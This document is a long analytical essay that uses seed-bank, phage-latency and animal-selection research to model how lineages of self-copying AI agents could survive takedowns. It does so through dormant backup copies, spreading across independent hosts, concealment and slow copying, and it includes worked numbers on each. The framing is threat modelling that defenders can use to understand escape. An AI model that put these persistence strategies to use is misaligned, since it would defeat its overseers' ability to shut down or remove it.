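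Uncertainty can make the best offspring size larger or smaller. Fox and Czesak report that models predict larger offspring when conditions vary within a population. Simons's results favour more, and therefore smaller, offspring, as long as the offspring differ. James, Hann and Holland (2023), in *Brood size in an uncertain world*, find that large changes between breeding seasons favour smaller broods. In their model, young in large broods grow more slowly and so spend longer at a vulnerable size. With their example numbers, an average of 0.91 offspring survive from a brood of three and 0.67 from a brood of one. If a food shortage halves the growth rate, their formula gives 0.28 and 0.45. The best strategy in their model is to match brood size to the food supply, which an agent could do only if it could predict its copies' income.

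### Conflict between parent and offspring

In the 12-credit example, a copy that received the whole budget would have a 92% chance of success instead of 50%. The best amount for an offspring to receive is therefore more than the best amount for the parent to give. *Maternal effects on offspring size and number in mosquitofish, Gambusia holbrooki* notes that researchers generally assume the mother prevails in this conflict, because she controls the size of her young.

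Whether selection favours offspring that take more depends on how closely related they are to their siblings. A copy that takes a third credit raises its own chance of survival from 50% to 67%, a gain of 0.17 survivors. The same credit would have produced 0.25 survivors if spent on siblings. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours taking the credit if relatedness to the siblings is below 0.17 ÷ 0.25, or about two-thirds. It therefore favours taking the credit among full siblings in most animals, whose relatedness is one-half, and leaving it among faithful copies, whose relatedness is close to 1.

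The larvae of some parasitic wasps are similar to faithful copies of an agent. The mother injects a single egg into another insect, and the egg divides into up to several thousand genetically identical larvae. Godfray and colleagues report that these larvae don't compete with one another, and that in some species a few become fighters that protect the rest and never mature sexually. Self-copying agents would start to compete with one another if some copies rewrote their own instructions to take more resources.

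### Know-how as provisioning

*The Evolution of Offspring Size* lists hormones, antioxidants and antibodies among the things an egg can carry besides food. An agent could similarly pass on notes about which work pays and which mistakes to avoid. Researchers have begun to study notes passed between generations of models.

A parent has to divide its credits among its copies, but it can give every copy the same notes and still keep them, and sending them takes almost no resources. If good notes halved the minimum starting budget to 0.5 credits, the best budget would fall to 1 credit, and the parent's 12 credits would start twelve copies and leave six survivors instead of three. Selection could then favour giving each copy fewer credits because its notes were better.

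Every copy must pay a little to process the notes, which may be out of date. The notes also make siblings more alike. If a parent recommends an unsafe way of storing money in its notes, all twelve copies may lose their money to the same thief.

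## Theory: dormant copies as insurance

A lineage whose copies share a weakness can lose every running copy at once, no matter how many it has made. Dormant copies could protect the lineage, because whatever stops the running copies may not affect them. Many organisms rely on dormancy in this way. *Principles of seed banks* (Lennon, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) reports that 90% or more of the bacteria and fungi in soil can be dormant.

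A dormant copy earns nothing and makes no new copies, so a lineage that keeps some copies dormant grows more slowly as long as nothing goes wrong. Biologists studied seed banks, the stocks of living seeds that plants leave in the soil, and worked out when dormancy is worth the slower growth.

### Growth that multiplies

Suppose a lineage of 100 copies triples in one period and shrinks to a quarter of its size in the next. It grows to 300 copies and then falls to 75, even though its average growth factor is (3 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or about 1.6. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean instead, because each period multiplies what the last one left. For two periods, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the growth factors, which here is √0.75, or about 0.87, so the lineage loses about 13% per period in the long run. A single growth factor of zero makes the geometric mean zero,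 since a lineage that has lost every copy cannot recover.

*On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) showed that the two averages can diverge so far that a population's expected size grows without limit while its chance of extinction approaches certainty. A few extremely lucky populations account for the high average, and nearly all the others die out.

Bet-hedging means accepting a lower average in return for less variation between good and bad periods. It pays when it raises the geometric mean.

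### Cohen's model and the sweep example

The standard model comes from Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). Each year, some of an annual plant's seeds germinate, and their yield depends on the weather. The rest stay in the soil, where some of them decay. Cohen worked out what fraction should germinate to maximize long-run growth.

The same model can describe a lineage of agents. Suppose each period has a 20% chance of a sweep, which destroys every active copy. Otherwise, each active copy becomes three. Dormant copies always survive, and at the start of each period the lineage restores the same split between active and dormant copies.

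For example, a lineage of 100 copies might keep 70 active and 30 dormant. After a good period it has 210 + 30 = 240 copies, of which 168 are active in the next period. After a sweep it has only the 30 dormant copies, of which 21 become active in the next period. The table shows the results for other splits.

| Active share | Average growth factor | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 |
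| 99% | 2.39 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 2.26 | 1.44 |
| 70% | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.52 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The all-active lineage has the highest average but dies at the first sweep. After ten periods, one founder has about 6,340 descendants on average, reflecting an 11% chance of 59,049 and an 89% chance of none. Keeping 1% dormant avoids immediate extinction, but each sweep kills so many copies that the lineage still shrinks in the long run. With 70% active, a typical run of eight good periods and two sweeps turns 100 copies into about 9,900.

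If p is the chance of a good period and Y is the number of copies each active copy becomes, then

best active share = (pY − 1)/(Y − 1)

With p = 0.8 and Y = 3, the best active share is 1.4 ÷ 2, or 0.7. Activating another 1% of the lineage would then raise growth in good periods by about 0.8% and reduce what survives a sweep by about 3.3%. Since good periods are four times as common as sweeps, the gain and the loss cancel. When Y is large, the best active share is close to p, so the share to keep dormant is roughly the chance of a sweep. If pY is 1 or less, active copies do no better on average than dormant ones, and none should be active.

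Desert plants broadly fit the theory. Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, used rainfall records to predict the best germination fraction for populations of a small desert herb, *Plantago insularis*, and got values from 10% to 78%. They followed four populations for four years, and those in historically drier places germinated a smaller fraction of their seeds on average. Desert Laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks* similarly reports that, in 21 years of data from Arizona, species whose success varied more from year to year kept more of their seeds dormant.

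### When active copies don't fall together

The insurance is valuable because a sweep hits all the active copies at once. If each active copy had an independent 20% chance of removal, a large lineage would lose about a fifth of its active copies every period and never have a disastrous period. It would grow steadily by a factor of 2.4 per period if every copy stayed active. Keeping 30% dormant would reduce that factor to 1.98 for almost no benefit.

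Blath, Hermann and Slowik (2020), in *A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks*, prove a stronger result for populations whose members live and die independently in constant conditions. If the population tends to grow, a seed bank lowers its chance of surviving, as long as active members with the dormancy trait have no more offspring in total than those without it. If the population tends to shrink, dormancy can delay extinction but not prevent it. Blath and colleagues note from other work that dormancy can still help in a stable environment if competition for resources is strong enough.

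Spreading active copies across places with separate risks also reduces the need for dormancy. Suppose the lineage divides its active copies equally among several places at the start of each period, and each place has its own 20% chance of a sweep.

| Separate places | Best dormant share | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 7% | 1.99 |
| 5 | 0.06% | 2.32 |

With five places, sweeps hit all of them in the same period only about once in 3,000 periods, so dormant copies add almost no protection. This assumes that the places fail independently. Text-file copies on five different hosts still share a point of failure if they all depend on the same model provider.

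Sweeps also have to be severe. Brown and Venable (1986), in *Evolutionary Ecology of Seed-Bank Annuals in Temporally Varying Environments*, restate Cohen's two conditions for keeping some seeds dormant and letting others germinate:

- The average success of a germinating seed must be higher than a dormant seed's chance of survival. Otherwise no seed should germinate.
- The harmonic mean of that success must be lower than a dormant seed's chance of survival. Otherwise every seed should germinate.

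The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the average of 1/success, so very bad years lower it sharply. In the sweep example it is zero. If each sweep missed 10% of active copies, the best dormant share would fall from 30% to 21%. If each sweep missed more than about 27% of them, the harmonic mean would exceed 1, and the lineage would do best with no dormant copies.

### When dormant copies decay

Dormant seeds can rot or be eaten, and a dormant agent could fail to restart because it has lost its account, its credentials no longer work, or the provider has retired its model. If s is the share of dormant copies that survive each period, the best active share becomes (pY − s)/(Y − s).

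| Dormant copies that survive each period | Best active share | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 1.58 |
| 90% | 71% | 1.54 |
| 50% | 76% | 1.32 |
| 20% | 79% | 1.07 |
| 10% | 79% | 0.93 |

Decay hardly changes the best split between active and dormant copies here, because total sweeps remove every active copy and only dormant ones can continue the lineage. Decay does slow growth, and if fewer than about 14% of dormant copies survive each period, no split can sustain the lineage.

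When sweeps are milder, the decay of dormant copies has more effect on the best split between active and dormant copies. If each sweep misses a fifth of active copies, the best dormant share is 10% when all dormant copies survive and zero when fewer than 79% do. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* finds that the survival of dormant seeds affects its model's predicted germination fractions more than any other trait it examined.

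These calculations assume that dormant copies fail gradually. If some sweeps destroy the dormant copies too, the long-run growth factor is zero for every split, because a total loss will eventually occur. Dormancy can still delay extinction. If one sweep in ten destroys every copy, a lineage with only active copies lasts 5 periods on average, while a lineage with a large dormant stock lasts about 50.

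Entering dormancy can also take up time that a cell could have spent reproducing. Lennon and colleagues report that a *Bacillus* bacterium takes about eight hours to form a spore. In ideal conditions, a cell that divides every 20 minutes could leave more than 10 million descendants in that time.

Storing an agent's files would take far fewer resources. The comparison with seeds is weakest for these files, because one stored set can start any number of copies, while a seed grows into only one plant. A lineage that could restart from a single backup wouldn't need to keep 30% of its copies dormant to preserve its files. The split would apply instead to resources it cannot duplicate, such as credits, accounts and machines. An agent that kept none of these in reserve might have nothing to run its backup on.

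### Random switching and switching on a signal

So far the lineage has kept a fixed share dormant because it cannot tell when a sweep is coming. In biology, a fixed share can arise if each individual switches at random. For example, a few cells in a bacterial colony enter dormancy by chance, which may help the colony survive antibiotics.

If copies had reliable warning of each sweep, they could all become dormant just before it and stay active otherwise. The lineage would then triple in good periods and lose nothing in bad ones. Its long-run growth factor would be 3^0.8, or 2.41, compared with 1.58 for the best fixed split.

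But watching for warnings uses resources in every good period and helps only when a sweep occurs. With a 20% chance of a sweep, the lineage could give up about 41% of its output in good periods (1.78 copies instead of 3) and still match the best fixed split. With a 2% chance, it could give up only about 9%. The same monitoring system can therefore be worth running when sweeps are frequent but not when they are rare, even if it never misses one.

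Lennon and colleagues describe a model that seems to show the opposite: switching in response to a signal does best when conditions change slowly, and random switching does best when they change at a moderate rate. The difference probably arises because individuals in that model respond to the signal only after conditions have turned bad. Reacting late does little harm if a bad spell lasts for many generations, but it doesn't help against a sweep that removes every active copy before any can respond. The model also includes a strategy of becoming dormant in advance, which does best when good and bad conditions alternate almost predictably from one generation to the next.

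Blath and colleagues find that in some environments only a population that switches at random can persist, while in others only one that responds to conditions can. This remains true when they hold total resources equal and account for the disadvantages of dormancy.

Most signals are imperfect, so it can help to respond to warnings and also keep some copies dormant when there is no warning. Suppose the lineage gets a warning before half of all sweeps, with no false alarms and no resources spent on detection. It should make every copy dormant after a warning and keep about 17% dormant the rest of the time, which gives a long-run growth factor of 1.83. If it kept none dormant without a warning, it would die out at the first unannounced sweep. In a 1967 sequel, *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist*, Cohen showed more generally that the best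 possible growth rate rises as signals become better predictors of yield.

Desert plants seem to combine predictive germination with bet-hedging. At Clauss and Venable's driest site, the fraction of *Plantago* seeds that germinated ranged from zero in one dry winter to 97% in a wet one, although the predicted best fixed fraction was 10%. In experiments, germination depended on the amount of water and the date. Gremer, Kimball and Venable, in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, also treat predictive germination and bet-hedging as strategies that a plant can combine.

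### When a virus should stay latent

Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, face a similar choice. Some always kill the cell they infect, releasing a hundred or more new viruses. Temperate phages can either do this or become latent, inserting their genes into the bacterium's chromosome. The bacterium then copies those genes each time it divides, and the virus can later become active and kill it.

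A phage usually reproduces much more slowly by lying latent in a bacterium than by killing it, so Levin and Stewart (1984), in *The population biology of bacterial viruses*, asked why any phage would be capable of latency. They concluded that latency is an adaptation to periods when bacteria are scarce. In those periods a latent virus already has a host, while a free virus can survive only a limited time outside a cell and will probably perish before it finds one.

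Maslov and Sneppen (2015), in *Well-temperate phage*, calculated how often a phage should choose latency. They adapted the engineer John Kelly's 1956 theory of gambling, which shows how much of a fortune to stake on a favourable but risky bet. In their simplest case, the killing viruses multiply by Y in good times and a collapse destroys all of them, while the number of latent viruses stays constant. The best latent share is then

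(chance of collapse) × Y/(Y − 1)

With a 20% chance of collapse and Y = 3, this is 30%, the same as the best dormant share in the sweep example. A killed cell usually releases many viruses, so the best latent share is close to the chance of collapse.

Maslov and Sneppen then extend the model so that some killing viruses survive a collapse and latent ones increase or decrease at a steady rate. Sharp boundaries separate the conditions in which a phage does best by always killing, sometimes staying latent, or always staying latent. If phages can spread among many environments that collapse independently, always killing eventually becomes the best strategy. Spreading across separate places reduces an agent lineage's need for dormancy for the same reason.

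The predictions fit some phage behavior. The phage lambda becomes latent more often in starved bacteria and in bacteria infected by several phages at once. Both conditions suggest poor prospects for new infections. But the model treats collapses in the number of bacteria as outside events, even though phages can cause them by killing their hosts.

*Eco-evolutionary dynamics of temperate phages in periodic environments* tests latency in a simulation of 100 daily growth cycles. Each cycle passed on 10% of the bacteria carrying latent viruses and a random, sometimes tiny, fraction of the free viruses. Only the temperate virus, which could either kill its host or stay latent, persisted. Viruses that always killed died out after a series of bad transfers, and viruses that always stayed latent died out because they produced too few copies.

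But a single best strategy need not take over. Kimchi, Meir and Wingreen (2024) point out in *Lytic and temperate phage naturally coexist in a dynamic population model* that phages with very different strategies live in the same places and attack the same bacteria. In their simulations, these phages coexist naturally once the model includes the changing numbers of phages and bacteria.

### Dormancy, latency, slow copying and concealment

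Writers often treat these four as one strategy of lying low, but they protect against different dangers.

| Strategy | Is the copy active? | Does it multiply? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormancy | No | No | Against events that destroy active copies |
| Latency | Mostly not | When its host does | Against a shortage of new hosts |
| Slow copying | Yes | Slowly | Against removal that copying provokes |
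| Concealment | Usually | At any rate | Against removal that depends on detection |

Lennon and colleagues count viral latency as a form of dormancy, but unlike a buried seed, a latent virus can become more common while dormant. The nearest equivalent for agents would be stored files that multiply only because somebody else copies whatever contains them.

Dormancy is different from slow copying and from concealment. A slow copier is still active, so a sweep destroys it along with the fast ones. A concealed copy may be active too. Concealment helps if defenders have to find each copy, but not if a provider retires the model that every copy uses. Dormant copies may be in plain view, like seeds in a vault. Turtel's prediction that escaped AIs would consume little, copy slowly and avoid investigation is therefore about slow copying and concealment, not dormancy. When a computer worm returns after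 a takedown, the survivors may have been dormant copies or active ones that nobody found.

Dormancy can favour faster copying. Brown and Venable show that when more seeds stay dormant, selection favours plants that, once germinated, do better in good years and worse in bad ones. Suppose a fast type of agent triples its active copies in a good period but loses them all in a sweep, while a cautious type only doubles them but keeps 30% in a sweep. Without dormancy, the fast type dies out at the first sweep, and the cautious type has a long-run growth factor of 1.37. If each type keeps the share of copies dormant that maximises its long-run growth, the cautious type's factor is still 1.37, but the fast type's is 1.58, so the fast type outgrows the cautious one.

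## Experiments on animals

In theory, removing members of a population can favour faster breeding, slower breeding or neither, depending on which ones die and how crowding affects the rest. Biologists have tested this by changing how animals die, or how crowded they are, and comparing the descendants. Comparisons between wild species are harder to interpret. Williams cited the long lives of birds as support for his view that safer animals age more slowly, but Chen and Maklakov (2013), in *The worm that lived*, point out that strong selection for efficient use of oxygen could explain them equally well. An experimenter who changes only the death rate can rule out such explanations.

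### Guppies moved above the waterfalls

Waterfalls in the mountains of northern Trinidad keep most predators out of the upper streams, but guppies live both above and below the falls. Those below mature younger, breed more often and have more young per litter than those above. The differences are genetic, and they evolved separately in several rivers.

In 1976 the biologist John Endler moved guppies from a site with predators into a tributary that had no guppies and none of their main predators. In 1990 David Reznick, Heather Bryga and Endler reported how the guppies had changed after 11 years. In an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Reznick et al. 1990*, Reznick explains that he collected females from both sites and compared their grandchildren in a California laboratory, so that the streams and the mothers' condition would not distort the results. The transplanted guppies had evolved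 to mature later and at a larger size, and their early litters contained fewer but larger young. In another transplant, only the males had changed after four years.

Reznick had predicted these changes because he thought the predators mainly killed adults, which would favour breeding early. He then marked guppies in seven streams with predators and seven with few, and found that predators raised the death rate about equally at every size. In a population with unlimited room, such an increase shouldn't change which life history selection favours. The table shows the share of adults that survived 30 days, along with later figures for newly stocked streams.

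| | Streams with predators | Streams with few predators | Newly stocked streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females | 57% | 78% | 87% |
| Males | 25% | 54% | 74% |

At these rates, about one adult female in 20 would survive another year in the safer natural streams, compared with one in 850 where predators are common.

Crowding was another possible explanation, because guppies with few predators become much more numerous and eat more of the available food. Reznick, Bassar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution* by tracking when the guppies evolved. The guppies should change fastest at the start if they evolved only because fewer of them died, but should change little until the stream became crowded if crowding mattered.

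The team released 38 pairs of guppies into each of two streams in 2008, and 52 and 64 pairs into two others in 2009. They counted the fish every month, with a better than 90% chance of catching any that were still alive, and each year they raised a sample of grandchildren in the laboratory. Males began to mature later only after about three years in the first two streams and two years in the others. The second two streams had started with three to six times as many fish per square metre, and reached peak density a year sooner. As the guppies multiplied, their food became scarcer than in guppy-free sections upstream, and young guppies grew more slowly. Males also matured later where the fish had been more crowded in the previous year.

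Crowding in these streams reduces births or the survival of young, not the survival of adults. De Vries and colleagues' simulations showed that heavier removal favours fast breeding under this kind of crowding, so the guppies fit the theory once it includes crowding. Reznick told Sridhar that the original explanation, based on which ages the predators killed, had not held up. The newer experiment is limited because all four populations came from one source, the yearly tests covered only males, and lower mortality may still have contributed directly.

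The delay matters to anyone watching a new population of self-copying agents. If crowding affected them in the same way, the copies might change little while they had plenty of room, and selection might alter their pace of copying only after they had filled the available space.

### Predators and ageing

Williams's hypothesis predicts that guppies living with predators will age sooner. Reznick, Bryant and colleagues (2004) found the opposite in *Effect of extrinsic mortality on the evolution of senescence in guppies*. In the laboratory, guppies from streams with predators started breeding earlier, had more young, stayed fertile to a later age and lived longer, according to the summary in *Genetic and Pharmacological Factors That Influence Reproductive Aging in Nematodes*.

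*The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* compares 240 guppies descended from four wild populations. In each of two river systems, one population came from a stream with predators and the other from a safer stream. The fish were the second generation born in the laboratory. Each family supplied two sisters, one raised on plenty of food and the other on less, so a difference in diet is unlikely to explain differences between the populations.

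The guppy results contradict a simple version of life-history theory in which breeding early and often must shorten life. As with the salmon that bears hunt, the reason may be that predators mostly catch fish in poor condition. But different abilities can age at different rates, so lifespan in a tank is an incomplete measure of ageing, especially for fish that would seldom grow old in the wild. Chen and Maklakov note that guppies from dangerous streams were also better at evading predators, but they mention this advantage only for early life.

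### Flies under crowding

Laurence Mueller and Francisco Ayala tested density-dependent selection in fruit flies in 1981. They kept some lines (populations bred separately) at low density and others at high density, and after eight generations measured how fast each line grew at different densities. The lines from uncrowded conditions grew faster per fly with 10 adults, but the lines from crowded conditions grew faster with 750 or 1,000. The growth rates of the fast and frugal lineages cross over in the same way.

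However, Mueller and Ayala found no such tradeoff among 25 other lines, each of which carried two identical copies of a chromosome from a wild population. The identical copies may have exposed harmful mutations, which can hide a tradeoff by making a line grow poorly at any density. Stronger evidence for the tradeoff came in 1991, when Mueller, Ayala and a colleague took flies that had lived uncrowded for nearly 200 generations and crowded some of them. After 25 generations, the crowded populations grew faster than the uncrowded controls at high density and slower at low density.

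Mueller reported in 1990 that crowding had made the larvae better at competing for food, partly by eating faster, and that fewer insects died as pupae, the stage between larva and adult. MacArthur and Wilson had expected crowding to favour efficient use of food, but the flies had become no more efficient. Eating faster probably helps because the food in a tube can run out, and a slow eater gains little by needing less if its neighbours finish the food first.

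Similarly, crowding among agents that shared a fixed monthly allowance might favour copies that claimed credits quickly over copies that could run on fewer. The R* rule, by contrast, assumes steady conditions.

### Flies under heavy mortality

Williams's hypothesis did better in an experiment that Stephen Stearns and colleagues published in 2000. They killed adult fruit flies twice a week, many in some lines and few in others, while holding population density constant. The flies in the high-mortality lines evolved to develop faster, become adults at a smaller size and lay more of their eggs early. They also evolved to die sooner, even when spared the extra killing.

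Density stayed constant, so the surviving flies did not gain much extra room, unlike the survivors in de Vries and colleagues' imagined experiment. Stearns's result shows that heavy removal can favour a faster life, but the conditions would be different if a defender took down copies and left more work and more servers for the survivors.

Early breeding can lead to faster ageing even when the risk of death doesn't differ. In *Selection for Early Reproduction Leads to Accelerated Aging and Extensive Metabolic Remodeling*, Hubert, Arnold and colleagues (2025) selected fruit flies directly for early reproduction, and the flies aged faster. The fly experiments therefore support a tradeoff that the guppies don't seem to show.

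### Random deaths and heat shock

Stearns's team killed flies at random, whereas predators, disease and hunger tend to kill animals in poor condition. In 2012, Hwei-yen Chen and Alexei Maklakov published an experiment on the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis remanei* that separated the number of deaths from their cause. They set up 16 populations, four under each of these conditions:

| | Low mortality | High mortality |
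|---|---|---|
| Random deaths | Few worms removed haphazardly | Many worms removed haphazardly |
| Heat shock | Mild heat kills few | Severe heat kills many |

After 12 generations, they gave the worms a couple of weeks without selection, to reduce any direct after-effects of the treatment, and then measured lifespan. High random mortality had produced shorter-lived worms, as Williams predicted, but the same rate of death from heat shock had produced longer-lived ones. By the seventh generation, a larger share of worms also survived heat shock, especially when the heat was severe.

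The long-lived females also laid more eggs in total than females from the lines with low random mortality. This surprised Chen and Maklakov, because longer survival usually comes with less reproduction. They suggest that protection may have few disadvantages in a laboratory with abundant food and almost no disease or predators. Later measurements showed, however, that males from the long-lived lines reproduced less successfully and young females grew more slowly.

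This is the closest animal analogue to takedowns that catch careless copies. Random deaths resemble a provider closing accounts by lottery, while heat shock resembles a check that well-maintained copies usually survive and neglected ones usually don't. Suppose that a careless copy spends its whole surplus of 4 credits a month on copying, at 8 credits per new copy, while a careful copy spends 0.8 of it on upkeep. The careless copy makes 0.5 new copies a month and the careful one 0.4. In a population with equal numbers of each, two policies that both remove 40% of all copies in the first month have opposite effects:

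| Takedowns | Growth of careless copies | Growth of careful copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random: 40% of each type | +10% | 0% |
| Selective: 60% of careless, 20% of careful | −10% | +20% |

The selective policy would also remove fewer copies each month as careful ones took over. The total grows by 5% in the first month under both random and selective takedowns, so a defender who watched only the totals would miss the difference.

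Heat shock is less like the takedowns in the visible-copier example, where the act of copying attracts attention. The worms died because they tolerated heat poorly, not because they had reproduced. Worms that tolerated heat well may have lived longer because the proteins that protect against heat also protect against other stresses. An agent that got better at surviving one kind of check would not necessarily get better at finding income or keeping its machine running.

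The cause of death also mattered in another experiment. In *Condition dependence of male mortality drives the evolution of sex differences*, Chen and Maklakov studied worms whose males died at a higher rate than females. When these deaths depended on the males' physical condition, the males evolved to age less than the females despite their higher death rate.

### Removing the largest fish

Fishing is a large-scale example of removal by humans. *The response of correlated traits following cessation of fishery-induced selection* notes that fishing mortality can exceed natural mortality by as much as 400%, and that fishing often removes mainly large fish. In 2002, David Conover and Stephan Munch tested the consequences with captive Atlantic silversides, small fish from the coast of New York. They removed 90% of each generation, taking the largest fish from some populations, the smallest from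 others and a random selection from the rest.

The populations that lost their largest fish gave the heaviest catch at first. Within four generations, they had evolved to grow more slowly and gave a lighter catch than the populations harvested at random. Those that lost their smallest fish evolved to grow faster and gave a heavier catch. Since all the populations lost the same proportion of fish, the size of the fish removed must have caused the difference.

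Size limits may favour either slow or fast growth. *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?* lists slower growth, earlier maturity and greater investment in reproduction as expected effects of fishing, whereas *Fisheries-induced life-history changes recover in experimentally harvested fish populations* lists faster juvenile growth. Slow growth keeps a fish below the catchable size for longer, but fast early growth may let it breed before anyone catches it. Similarly, if a provider closed the accounts that used the most computing power, selection might favour copies that used little, or copies that used a lot briefly and reproduced before the account closed.

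Biologists also disagree about how long the changes last. Tibbetts (2009), in *Reversing Human Impacts on Fish Evolution*, reports that Conover's later work showed a slow reversal after harvesting stopped. *The evolutionary legacy of size-selective harvesting extends from genes to populations* found that small changes in several traits could together strongly affect population growth. Its results suggest that adaptation to harvesting can keep a population productive under heavy fishing but can also slow its later recovery, and perhaps prevent it from returning to its former level. In the more recent recovery experiment, life-history traits did recover after harvesting ended.

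### Why the speed may not carry over

These experiments can establish what caused a population to change and in which direction. The speed depends on inheritance, which would work differently in agents. Animal breeders estimate the change after one generation of selection as

change in offspring = heritability × difference between the selected parents and the average

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that parents predictably pass on to their offspring. Across eight studies of fish life-history traits such as age at maturity, it averaged 0.31. If the fish that survived to breed had matured 10 days earlier than average, their offspring would therefore mature about 3 days earlier. Copies that inherited their parents' timing exactly would mature the full 10 days earlier.

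But exact copying can also leave selection with no inherited variation to act on. The guppies, flies, worms and silversides all started with plenty of it, and sexual reproduction kept recombining it. A lineage founded by one agent and copied perfectly would have none, so it would not change however many copies a defender removed. If one copy then rewrote its instructions to copy half as often, it could pass on the entire change at once. Results from 12 generations of worms or 11 years of guppies therefore can't be used to predict how quickly agents would respond.

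## Experiments on bacteria and viruses

Bacteria and viruses resemble self-copying agents more closely than guppies or flies do. A bacterium reproduces by dividing in two, so its offspring inherit nearly all its traits. Selection still has variation to act on because the populations are enormous. In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, roughly one division in a thousand introduces a mutation, and a flask can hold a billion cells, so each generation brings hundreds of thousands of new mutants. A population of a thousand agents that copied themselves just as faithfully would produce about one new mutant per generation.

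Microbial generations are short, often under an hour. Viruses and antibiotics frequently kill bacteria, and bacteria evolve resistance to the viruses. Biologists can freeze microbes and later have them compete against their descendants.

### Restraint among viruses that share hosts

A phage that kills bacteria quickly can run out of them. In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested whether phages could evolve restraint under this threat. They spread *E. coli* and the phage T4 over large networks of wells and regularly carried samples between wells. In some networks the samples went only to nearby wells, and in others they could go to any well.

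Rapacious phages displaced restrained ones when the two competed for the same bacteria, but restrained phages produced more viruses when they had the bacteria to themselves. Restrained phages came to dominate under local transfer, and rapacious phages evolved under unrestricted transfer.

Some invented numbers show why the pattern of transfer matters. Suppose a well of restrained phages releases 100 viruses and a well of rapacious ones releases 40. A well with both also releases 40, of which 36 are rapacious. If the two kinds are equally common and never share a well, restrained phages produce 100 of every 140 new viruses, or 71%. If they share every well, the restrained share falls to 10%. Local transfer keeps most wells unmixed because neighbouring phages usually have a recent common ancestor.

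A very small genetic change can make a phage rapacious. Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, traced this behavior to mutations in a single T4 gene, rI, which were more common under unrestricted transfer. T4 normally delays bursting its host if more phages attack the same cell, and uses the extra time to make more viruses. The rI mutants burst the cell without this delay.

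Agents that could start new copies on any server or free account would be more like the phages under unrestricted transfer, because unrelated lineages would often share a pool of resources.

Local transfer doesn't always produce restraint, though. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, by Leggett, Wild and colleagues, starts from the standard prediction that local transfer favours viruses that transmit less. A virus can transmit less by sparing its hosts or by killing them so fast that it makes few new viruses. Killing fast gives it an advantage over other viruses in the same cell. The team mixed viruses that kill another bacterium quickly or slowly in 24 networks of 12 wells and followed them for about 20 viral generations. They added enough viruses for several to infect many of the cells at once. As the title indicates, fast killing can win under these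 conditions.

Apparent restraint sometimes benefits the virus that shows it. In *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages*, phages that spread across plates of bacteria for 550 generations evolved to attach to cells more slowly, through one change in the protein of their outer shell. The mutants took as long as their ancestors to burst a cell and released as many viruses, but they cleared larger patches and left more viruses per unit of area. A computer model suggested that less sticky phages drift further before infecting a cell, so they reach fresh bacteria sooner.

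Competition between rivals can also favour restrained growth. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr used three strains of *E. coli* that beat one another in a cycle, like the raiders, guarded copies and plain copies. One strain made toxins that killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew a resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin-maker. If the resistant strain grows faster, it removes more toxin-makers. The sensitive strain then spreads and displaces the resistant strain, which is therefore harmed by its own faster growth.

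Nahum and colleagues kept the bacteria in 96-well plates, transferring samples every 12 hours, and then tested how well eight resistant descendants from each of five replicates per treatment competed. The resistant bacteria were the weakest competitors where transfer was local and all three strains were present. They competed better if transfer was unrestricted or if they had evolved without the other two strains, so local transfer alone did not explain the weaker competition. The researchers inferred slower growth from weaker competition, and found no difference in the number of cell divisions that could explain the result.

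### Early and late in an epidemic

According to *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, the two main factors that can favour less aggressive viruses are local transmission and the shortage of uninfected hosts that develops as an epidemic spreads.

Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, tested the second factor with phage lambda, which can either kill an *E. coli* cell or lie latent in its chromosome. They put ordinary lambda, which is mostly latent, in competition with a single-mutation variant that mostly kills. At the temperature of the experiment, ordinary lambda became latent about six times as often as the variant.

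The team set up eight chemostats and sampled them every hour. In four of them, about 1% of the bacteria carried a virus at the start, and in the other four, all the bacteria did. The two virus strains were equally common among the infected cells.

| Bacteria infected at the start | First 7 hours | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Virulent strain gains | Virulent strain loses |
| 100% | Virulent strain loses | Virulent strain loses |

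In the chemostats that started with 1% of the bacteria infected, the virus reached nearly every cell in about 10 hours, and the virulent strain's share began to fall shortly before that. A second experiment started with 1%, 10% or 99% of the bacteria infected. The virulent strain's peak was lower when more cells were infected at the start.

This experiment directly tests whether the favoured strategy changes as a population fills its environment. Differences in strains or growing conditions can't explain the reversal, because both were the same in every chemostat. The passage of time can't explain it either, because the virulent strain lost from the beginning in chemostats where no uninfected hosts remained. The result fits a theory that had existed for years. Cressler and colleagues describe a consensus among models that more virulent parasites should dominate early in an epidemic than after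 it settles down.

The reversal occurs because a cell with a latent lambda is immune to further infection by lambda. Once nearly every cell has one, a virus that kills its host releases offspring with almost nowhere to go, while a latent virus continues to multiply as its host divides. Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics*, showed that at this stage

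change in ln(virulent ÷ ordinary) per hour = α(ordinary) − α(virulent)

where α is the rate at which latent viruses reactivate and kill their hosts. To check their method, they simulated an epidemic with rates of 0.007 an hour for the ordinary strain and 0.02 for the virulent one. At those rates, the ratio of virulent to ordinary viruses halves about every 53 hours. The virulent strain can therefore remain common long after it has stopped being favoured, much as the fast lineage did in the fast and frugal pair.

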